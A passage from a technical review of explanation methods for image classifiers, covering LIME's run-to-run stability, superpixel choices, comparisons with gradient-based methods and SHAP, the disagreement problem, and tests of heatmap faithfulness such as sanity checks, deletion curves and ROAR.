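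The gain in stability comes entirely from the guess. Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish BayLIME from LIME when the guess was uninformative, and with no samples BayLIME would return the same guess every time. They acknowledge that a bad guess can make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad", but a rough guess may still contain useful information. They tested this on two networks with backdoors, meaning that someone had trained each network to respond to a small trigger pattern, and took their guesses from a tool that tries to locate such triggers. The tool's overlap with the true trigger was 0.000 for one network and 0.150 for the other. Combining it with LIME raised LIME's overlap from 0.385 to 0.406 for the first network and from 0.599 to 0.637 for the second.

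Tan and colleagues instead draw copies that are already close to the photo, which removes the need for sample weights. Each superpixel stays unchanged with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the width of their kernel. At σ = 1 this is 0.73. At σ = 0.25, the default width, it is 0.9999999, so with 20 superpixels only about one copy in 440,000 would differ from the photo. Runs at that width would agree mainly because nearly all their copies were identical to the photo. *GLIME* also lets a user add random noise to the image instead of replacing superpixels. The explanation then doesn't depend on a replacement value, but it measures the effect of small disturbances rather than the effect of removing a region.

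Slack and colleagues leave LIME's weights unchanged and put an interval around each one. They treat a copy's score as the surrogate's prediction plus a random error, with larger errors allowed for copies further from the original, and derive the range of weights that fits the samples. On photographs divided into 20 superpixels, their 95% intervals from 100 copies contained the weights from 10,000 copies in 91.4% to 94.8% of cases, depending on the class of photo. They use the same calculation to predict how many more copies a given precision requires. No single default suits every image, since the number for images of the handwritten digit 4 ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and up to 20,000 at stricter ones.

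With these intervals, a user can see when a ranking is still undecided. But they cover the weight that LIME would give after many samples, which can itself be misleading, like the 0.125 for each piece of snow in the four-superpixel detector. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that a linear fit may fail for strongly non-linear models, and they report the surrogate's misfit as a separate quantity that does not vanish with more samples.

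Run-to-run noise also gives a baseline for other comparisons. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping numerical features into bins changed LIME's attributions in all six conditions tested, but only two of the changes were larger than what simply rerunning LIME would produce. Anyone who reports that a new setting alters a heatmap should therefore first report how much the heatmap varies between runs with the same settings.

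### Segmentation

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of superpixels affects LIME's explanations. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. They explained its predictions for test pages from three categories it often confused: invoices, budgets and forms. LIME blacked out regions in between 100 and 8,000 copies of each page and fitted a linear surrogate without a penalty.

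Researchers compared several ways of dividing a page image into regions for LIME. They tested quickshift, which is LIME's default; SLIC, which forms compact patches of similar colour; the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text; and regular grids, alone and combined with the text boxes. To measure stability, they ran LIME repeatedly on the same page and computed the rank correlation between the resulting rankings of the regions.

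| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | Surrogate R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid, ignoring text | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Text boxes also had the best deletion and insertion scores, two common tests of faithfulness. Telnoff and colleagues attribute the advantage to regions that match a document's structure. For stability, the number of regions seems to matter at least as much. The most stable segmentation was a grid of 16 rectangles placed without regard to the text, and adding increasingly fine grids to the text boxes made them less stable than SLIC. With more regions, LIME has to estimate more weights from the same number of copies.

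Quickshift has a higher R² than SLIC, although its rankings are much less repeatable. One possible reason is that a surrogate with many weights and no penalty can fit the peculiarities of the particular copies it was trained on. Part of the higher R² would then reflect noise.

The choice of regions also affected whether LIME revealed a shortcut. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code specific to their category, and earlier studies found that obscuring these codes lowers networks' accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages and found that LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code ranked in the top five on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and in one case it was 71st. They explain that the code is small, so SLIC often merges it with the blank paper around it or splits it among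 several patches.

Telnoff and colleagues selected these pages because text boxes had ranked the code first, which favors text boxes in the comparison. The pages don't show how often SLIC found a code that text boxes missed. Still, the result shows that a shortcut can rank first under one segmentation and be practically invisible under another. More copies would not necessarily reconcile the two rankings, since blacking out a code is a different intervention from blacking out a patch that contains half of it. Both sets of weights could be accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the SLIC heatmap that the network ignores the code.

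A segmentation that produces better-looking heatmaps is not necessarily more faithful. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, used LIME to explain 85 correct detections of malaria in blood cells. They compared the top superpixel with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection. The average overlap was 0.52 for default quickshift, 0.89 for quickshift with tuned settings, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for compact watershed. But they had tuned the segmentations to maximise this overlap, which measures plausibility. If the network had relied on a stain at the edge of the slide, the same tuning would still have favoured superpixels that fit the marked area.

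*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user draw the regions or upload a mask, and an algorithm then divides the areas inside and outside these regions. This helps with partly hidden objects and with medical images, where automatic superpixels often cover parts of two organs. It also makes the explanation depend on what the user chooses to outline. If someone outlines the husky carefully but leaves the background in a few large pieces, the explanation will be more detailed for the dog than for the snow.

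### What other methods compute

The simplest alternative to LIME is the plain gradient. For a class score f and the value x_u of pixel u, the attribution is

G_u = ∂f/∂x_u

The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the model's score changes as that pixel's value changes. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel, and the heatmap usually shows the absolute values. The gradient doesn't measure how much the pixel's current value adds to the score. In a linear model, a pixel with coefficient λ_u has gradient λ_u whether it is black or white.

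Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image b to the photo x:

IG_u = (x_u − b_u) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂x_u dt

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the scores of the photo and the baseline.

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) works inside a convolutional network, a type of network that passes small filters over the image. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps A^k, each a coarse grid that records where the network detected a certain pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map's N cells and uses the averages to combine the maps:

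α_k = (1/N) Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij

L = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Grad-CAM then enlarges the grid L to the size of the photo. In a standard ResNet, the grid is 7 × 7 for a 224 × 224-pixel photo, so the smooth blobs in the heatmap come largely from the enlargement. A cell can also respond to content well outside the square it covers in the heatmap.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods based on the Shapley value. If v(S) is the score when only the superpixels in set S are visible, the value of superpixel j among d superpixels is

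φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S with j) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. The factor in square brackets is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. In KernelSHAP's version of the LIME fit, a copy with m of the d superpixels on has the sample weight

(d − 1) / ( C(d, m) · m · (d − m) )

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m superpixels. With 20 superpixels, a copy with one superpixel off counts about 49,000 times as much as a copy with ten off. Under LIME's default kernel, it counts only twice as much.

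These definitions give different answers even when every calculation is exact. Suppose the "wolf" score is a²b, where a is the brightness of the snow and b is the brightness of the muzzle. Both are 1 in the photo and 0 after replacement.

| Method | Snow | Muzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, wide kernel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
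| Drop in score when removed alone | 1 | 1 |

The two gradient methods rank the snow higher because the score is more sensitive to small changes in the snow's brightness than in the muzzle's. The other methods compare only images in which each region is fully present or fully absent, and by that comparison the snow and the muzzle are equally necessary.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often such differences occur and what people do about them. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them accepted that values from different methods aren't comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which features rank highest, in what order and with what sign. One participant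 recalled a loan denial for which one explanation counted a past bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against. The participant would have trusted the prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, drawing enough samples that the attributions had mostly stopped changing. For photographs they used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. LIME and KernelSHAP's rankings of superpixels had a rank correlation of 0.90, and the two methods shared 95% of their top features. The superpixels were object outlines that came with the data set, which usually divide a photo into only a few regions and so make agreement easier. For individual pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Agreement was also poor on news texts, where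 most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top words at the same rank.

A common reply is that the methods measure different things and need not agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls a disagreement informative only if the methods share the same baseline, path, distribution of altered inputs and rule for scoring a partly hidden input. A result from Krishna and colleagues supports this reply quite well. On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity to small changes, while the second takes account of the feature's value.

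Explanations can also differ because methods hide features differently. *GRANITE* (2026) includes an example in which one feature adds 2x to a model's output. Methods disagree even about this feature if some replace a hidden feature independently of the rest and others infer it from correlated features. For the husky photo, the corresponding choice is between painting the snow grey and letting an image generator fill the gap to match its surroundings.

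The reply doesn't justify differences between two LIME runs or a KernelSHAP estimate from too few samples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that both methods explain the same score with the same regions, comparing their baselines and their rules for hidden features, and measuring each method's error against a run with many more samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement. If the plain gradient and LIME measure different things, then neither heatmap simply shows "what the model looked at", and the user has to decide which quantity matters for the decision at hand.

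Practitioners rarely used a measure such as fidelity to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations from a model that predicted criminal risk scores. When the explanations disagreed, participants most often based their preference on the method's theory or publication date (33%) or on how well the explanation matched their intuition (32%). Of the 14 who had met disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way of resolving them, and 14% proposed a measure such as fidelity. Choosing by intuition is especially risky because it favors plausible explanations and will tend to discard a heatmap that shows an unexpected shortcut.

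Agreement between explanations does not prove that they are faithful to the model. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that methods can agree and still all be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective. This produces a different model whose explanations agree more, so it cannot show which explanation of the original model was right.

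### Different models, different heatmaps

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same input, across 20 tabular data sets. In 76.8% of cases, the two models differed in at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they had none in common. In one example, a person's sex was among the top features for a logistic regression but not for a model built from decision trees, so an audit for discrimination would flag only the regression. Both explanations may be correct, since two models can reach the same label from different evidence.

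In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested this on images. They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They froze six pre-trained networks and trained a small add-on network on top of each to predict the average rating, repeating the training ten times per architecture with different random seeds and data splits. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at between 0.50 and 0.63. Noise in the ratings limited any model to a correlation of about 0.82.

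Within an architecture, the heatmaps were mostly stable. For Grad-CAM, the average correlation between seeds was 0.99 for four of the architectures, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. For LIME, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. The most important regions overlapped less, with values of 0.41 to 0.81 for the top 5% of pixels in Grad-CAM heatmaps and 0.39 to 0.52 for LIME's top regions. These figures probably overstate how stable the heatmaps would be if a whole network were retrained, because only the add-on changed from seed to seed.

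For Grad-CAM and LIME, heatmaps agreed much less between architectures than within one. Between architectures, Grad-CAM heatmaps correlated weakly to moderately on average, and LIME's correlations were low. A third method slides black squares of three sizes over the image and records the change in the prediction. Its average correlations were near zero, except for 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19, two versions of the same design. The near-zero figures are the hardest to interpret. This method took about two hours per image for all 60 trained models, so Re Depaolini and Hasson did not measure how well its heatmaps agreed within an architecture. Some of the apparent disagreement could therefore be fine-grained noise.

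At least part of that gap reflects real differences between the models. Ratings of authenticity in this data set correlated at 0.84 with ratings of image quality, so a network could do well by judging quality alone. When Re Depaolini and Hasson statistically removed the influence of quality, the remaining correlation with authenticity was 0.01 and 0.03 for the two VGG networks and between 0.15 and 0.24 for the other four. The VGG networks also had the most distinctive Grad-CAM heatmaps. Since a test that used no heatmaps confirmed that the two groups of models relied on different information, identical heatmaps would have been more suspicious than different ones.

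The same argument is weaker for pairs such as Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, whose predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.62 and 0.63. Their heatmaps may differ because they use different cues, or because the methods describe one or both of them badly. LIME's surrogates accounted for only about 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs, which leaves plenty of room for bad descriptions. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates two parts of this variation. For the attribution R of one region and a randomly trained model Θ,

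Var(R) = Var(E[R | Θ]) + E[Var(R | Θ)]

The first term measures how much the average explanation varies between models, and the second measures the noise from rerunning the explanation method on a fixed model. One LIME run per model gives only the total, so an auditor needs several runs on each model to separate the two. Even then, a bias that appears in every run would count towards the first term and look like a real difference between models.

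For psychology, the weak agreement means that a heatmap from one successful model is poor evidence about which cues people use. Someone who has deployed a particular network has less reason to care what a different network would have relied on. But the study also found no evidence that stable heatmaps indicate good predictions. Across six architectures and four measures of consistency, the correlation between an image's prediction error and the consistency of its Grad-CAM heatmaps across seeds lay between −0.14 and 0.10, and was never statistically significant.

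## How the faithfulness of a heatmap is tested

When two heatmaps of the same prediction disagree, the user can't tell which is faithful by looking at them, so researchers have built indirect tests. Some researchers apply an explanation method to cases where they already know the correct explanation. Others damage the network, or cover the regions that the heatmap marks, and record what changes. Medical researchers often compare the heatmap with an area that a doctor has outlined. Each test depends on an assumption that can fail, and the tests often rank the same methods differently.

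### Known answers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough to interpret directly. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and restricted each model to at most ten words per review, so they knew exactly which words it used. They then used LIME to select ten words per review and measured its recall, the share of the words the model used that LIME found. Average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews.

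The result is good evidence that LIME finds the right words when a model uses only a few. It applies less well to photographs, because superpixels, unlike words, are not units the model uses. Recall also ignores the size of the weights, so it would be 100% for the detector with snow in four pieces, even though LIME's weights greatly understate how much each piece matters.

Some tests use artificial images whose contents are known. *FunnyBirds* (2023) has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Because a computer draws the birds, it can redraw the same bird without its beak, so no grey patch is needed to hide it. The change in the score shows how much the network relied on the beak. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never produces a valid bird of another species.

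Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, compared ten attribution methods on networks that answer questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. If the question is what colour the small cube is, the attribution should lie on the cube. Some of their results on this test contradicted earlier comparisons.

This design derives the correct heatmap from the question rather than from the network, so it assumes that a network that answers correctly used the object it was asked about and little else. That is usually reasonable, but a network may have to compare the cube with larger objects to recognise it as small, and a faithful heatmap would then lose points for highlighting those objects. *FunnyBirds* avoids this assumption by measuring how each network responds to a missing part. In both kinds of test, a method could do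 well on tidy drawings but fail on photographs with overlapping objects and informative backgrounds.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a minimal requirement, that a network's explanations should change if the network changes drastically. In the first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared heatmaps of the same image before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so if its heatmaps match those of a properly trained network, the heatmaps can't be describing the relationship between images and labels.

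The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM heatmap. The heatmaps from both methods hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces sharp transitions in an image without using a network, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. A crisp outline of a bird may therefore convince a user that the network recognised the bird when the heatmap has only traced the edges in the photo.

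The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the attributions kept their signs. Heatmaps of absolute values still resembled the originals after several blocks of layers had become random, but with signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. The resemblance probably persisted because the method multiplies the gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the shape of the bird remains visible even when the gradient is random. Displaying only absolute values therefore hides the signs, which are the part of the heatmap that depends most on the network.

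Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures came from the choice of task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a heatmap may correctly highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network. They designed tasks that rule this out. In one, they put two small photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to the first of two groups. Guided Backpropagation passed on this task because it marked the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained ones. They saw no reason in these results to prefer the plain gradient.

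Their evidence covers two methods and consists largely of example heatmaps judged by eye. It does show that a method can fail on one task and still produce heatmaps that depend on the network on another. But users mostly have ordinary photographs, and on those Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same heatmap for a trained network and one with random weights.

A different objection concerns the methods that pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined a measure of similarity that these tests often use, the structural similarity index. One of its factors is

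(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so the index is near zero as well, which is the best possible result in this test. A "heatmap" of random dots would pass with top marks. Since gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, some of the plain gradient's good result may be due to noise.

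Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful explanation should not change completely when the top layers are randomised, because the lower layers remain as trained. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, and the lake should stay dark in the heatmap. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to stay important. By their theorem, when one group of units responds ten times as strongly as another group of the same size and its contribution to a unit in the next layer is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it in only about 3% of random draws. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry values past a layer unchanged, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer were still clearly correlated.

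Binder and colleagues tested heatmap methods on 1,000 photographs. Guided Backpropagation did poorly in the randomisation test, but it did clearly better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients when they covered the marked regions with blurred patches. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check, because a larger change in the heatmap doesn't mean the method is better. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) partly follows this advice by describing the test as a complementary diagnostic. It reports that heatmaps from the SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of a network were randomised.

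Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* leaves LIME's row blank in its table of published randomisation results. LIME uses only the network's scores, so its weights should change whenever the scores on the altered copies do. However, a researcher testing LIME this way would first have to measure how much its weights vary between runs, because that variation could otherwise make LIME pass.

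### Removing what the heatmap marks

The most common tests cover or restore regions of the photo in the order the heatmap ranks them. In the deletion test, the researcher covers the highest-ranked region, then the next, and records the class score each time. The result is the area under the curve of these scores. A smaller area is better because the score should fall quickly if the heatmap ranked the regions well. The insertion test starts with a completely covered photo and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a larger area is better.

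Suppose the husky photo has four regions of equal size, and the network gives it a "wolf" score of 0.88. Heatmap A ranks the regions snow, muzzle, body, sky, and heatmap B ranks them muzzle, sky, body, snow.

| Share of the photo covered | Score, following heatmap A | Score, following heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
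| Area under the curve | 0.25 | 0.66 |

Heatmap A scores better, although most people would find B more plausible. If restoring the regions in A's order gives scores of 0.05, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.88, its insertion area is 0.64. Many researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives A a final score of 0.39. Only the order of the regions affects these scores. Two heatmaps that rank the regions in the same order, with the snow first, would score the same even if one gave the snow a weight of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.3.

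The test assumes that the score falls because the network has lost information. The score may also fall because the network was not trained on images with flat patches. For example, one classifier could no longer recognise a freight car once its background was grey. Milder replacements, such as blurring, remove too little information. When Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 photographs, the average score for the right class was still 0.32.

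*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 explanation methods with over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. The problem arises even in linear models, such as one that computes 2a + b from two pixels. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, setting a pixel to zero changes the output by 0.2 for a and by 0.9 for b, so b appears more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 1.0 for a and 0.5 for b, so a appears more important. The paper also proved that, for linear models, integrated gradients is among the best methods when the replacement is zero, and the plain gradient is among the best when the replacement is added noise.

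Insertion rankings looked much more stable in their experiments because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything the network normally sees. An insertion curve begins with images that consist mostly of replacement content, so a method can score well by quickly making the image look normal again, whether or not it has found the evidence for the class. Picard and colleagues tried 11 replacements and found none that both removed information well and kept the images natural. For most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even when the whole image was replacement content. They then designed a replacement for each network, which improved the trade-off.

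A removal test can also miss the same features as the method it tests. For example, a deletion test that replaces each region with its mean colour would confirm the near-zero weight that LIME gives to smooth snow under its default settings.

### Seven methods on breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much this matters in a medical setting. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches that exchange information through a mechanism called attention, to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They applied seven heatmap methods to 116 test scans and ran the deletion test with four replacement strategies. Three strategies filled the deleted areas with black, white or the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, made the network ignore the deleted patches instead of filling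 them.

Two of the seven methods produce the same heatmap for every class. The table gives the deletion areas (lower is better) for four of the other five. The fifth, GMAR, scored much like Grad-SAM.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
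| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods scored close to random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. The black value was ten standard deviations below the mean, darker than anything in the test scans, so covering almost any region disrupted the network's predictions. With attention masking, the same heatmaps scored clearly better than random. A researcher who had tried only black patches could have concluded that none of these methods works.

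Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the rankings change with the replacement, but the top places change only slightly. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the first two places in every column, and the differences between them are within the margin of error. The choice of replacement had a much larger effect on whether the test could distinguish a heatmap from a random order.

Other choices in the test also affected the scores. When Poolpol and colleagues counted only the first 30% of the removals, Gradient Attention Rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117. When they averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three classes, to compare it fairly with methods that don't distinguish classes, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, so much of its advantage had come from targeting a specific class. The study covers one task and one network, which classified only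 57% of the test scans correctly, so the order of the methods may well differ for other tasks and networks.

### Retraining and more natural replacements

One way to address the problem of unnatural images is to train a network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate than one trained after removing random pixels, the heatmaps had marked informative pixels. The benchmark takes a lot of computation because it repeats the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed.

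Several popular methods did little better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that when integrated gradients or either of two other methods chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better.

But ROAR evaluates heatmaps with a different network from the one they explain. Suppose the original classifier used only snow, although the animals' muzzles would have worked equally well. A perfectly faithful heatmap marks the snow. ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to use the muzzles and is just as accurate, so the heatmap gets a bad score. ROAR measures whether the marked pixels contain information that the rest of the image lacks, which depends more on the data than on the original network.

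ROAR also favours smooth heatmaps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that processing finished heatmaps without using the network or the data often improved their ROAR scores. Such processing can't add information about the network, so a higher score alone does not show that a heatmap contains more information about it. They traced the effect to a bias towards blurry masks. This bias may explain some of Grad-CAM's success, since its heatmaps are smooth by construction.

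*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposed ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which avoids retraining. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the removed area less visible. With this filling, the rankings of eight methods with and without retraining had a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. ROAD can therefore stand in for the retrained version and needs less computation, but it shares some of its faults. Song and colleagues found the same link between blur and good scores in ROAD. Filling pixels from their neighbours can also restore what was removed, as when a patch of snow is surrounded by more snow.

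### Overlap with what people mark

In medicine, researchers often have a doctor's outline of the lesion and can measure how well a heatmap overlaps with it. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. They also asked other radiologists to mark the same X-rays, to see how well radiologists agree with each other. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

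Low overlap between a heatmap and a doctor's outline of a lesion is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use heatmaps to locate disease, but it is much weaker evidence about faithfulness. The heatmap may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network used something outside the lesion. One pneumonia detector, for example, relied partly on a metal token to identify the hospital. A faithful heatmap would mark the token and score badly, while an unfaithful one would score well if it marked the lung. Overlap with a doctor's outline therefore measures plausibility, and it tests faithfulness only if someone has shown by other means that the network relies on the lesion.

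Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of the gap for small findings, since its large cells can't trace a thin line. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that a bigger network doesn't reliably help, based on a comparison that includes X-rays of collapsed lungs.

A large target area can also inflate overlap scores. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 explanation methods on eight network architectures with 1,000 photographs. One of their measures was the pointing game, which counts a hit if the heatmap's brightest pixel lies inside a rectangle around the object. The rectangles covered 59% of the image on average, so a randomly chosen pixel would score about 0.6. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that could run scored at least 0.92, and Grad-CAM scored 1.00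 on three other networks.

Nishankar and colleagues then measured what share of the heatmap lay inside the object's exact outline, where a random heatmap would score 0.18. On this stricter measure, Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fell to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues did not compute this measure for LIME. A heatmap with half its attribution outside the object may still be faithful if the network uses the background.

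### LIME's scores on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues also scored the heatmaps for faithfulness and stability. These are LIME's results:

| Network | Pointing game | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 1.31 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.87 | −0.014 | −0.051 | 1.68 |
| Swin-B | 0.86 | −0.001 | −0.248 | 1.90 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.86 | −0.005 | −0.255 | 1.79 |
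| MaxViT-S | 0.80 | 0.014 | −0.162 | 3.18 |
| MobileViT | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 1.50 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.80 | −0.011 | 0.097 | 1.27 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.90 | −0.038 | 0.038 | 1.63 |

Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and checks whether sets with a higher total attribution cause a larger drop in the score. All values in the benchmark, including LIME's, are close to zero (−0.072 to 0.085), and a statistical test could not distinguish the methods (p = 0.57). The settings probably explain much of this. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, and removing so few scattered pixels rarely changes a prediction. The near-zero values therefore don't show that all 13 methods are unfaithful.

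The faithfulness estimate removes pixels in blocks of 448 and also correlates attribution with the drop in the score. LIME's estimate is negative on four of the eight networks, which would mean that the regions it ranked higher tended to matter less. This may be partly an artefact, because Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every heatmap before scoring it. A superpixel that LIME had marked as strong evidence against the class therefore counted as highly important, even though removing it would raise the score. The differences between methods on this measure were not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

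Max-sensitivity measures how much a heatmap changes when the image changes very slightly, so lower is better. RISE, which averages the model's scores for thousands of randomly masked copies of the image, did best, scoring between 0.19 and 0.44. LIME was significantly less stable, though some of its instability may be ordinary noise between runs. LIME also took 1.5 seconds per image, while Grad-CAM took 0.03.

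A method's good result on one network is weak evidence that it will do well on another. When the methods were ranked by pointing-game score on each network, the average correlation between networks' rankings was only 0.35. Grad-CAM tied for first on ResNet-50 with a score of 0.98 but came last on EfficientViT-B2 with 0.55, below the random baseline.

### What a good score licenses

The breast MRI results support the claim that, for this network and similar scans, removing patches by attention masking lowers the network's confidence sooner, on average, in Grad-CAM's order than in HiResCAM's. A hospital with the same network could reasonably choose Grad-CAM on that basis. It would have to repeat the test for a different network or a different way of removing patches.

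A method's average faithfulness score does not show whether its heatmap for the next patient is faithful. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, a single method's faithfulness correlation typically varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, more than the difference between the highest and lowest method averages. Even the method with the best average can therefore produce many unfaithful heatmaps.

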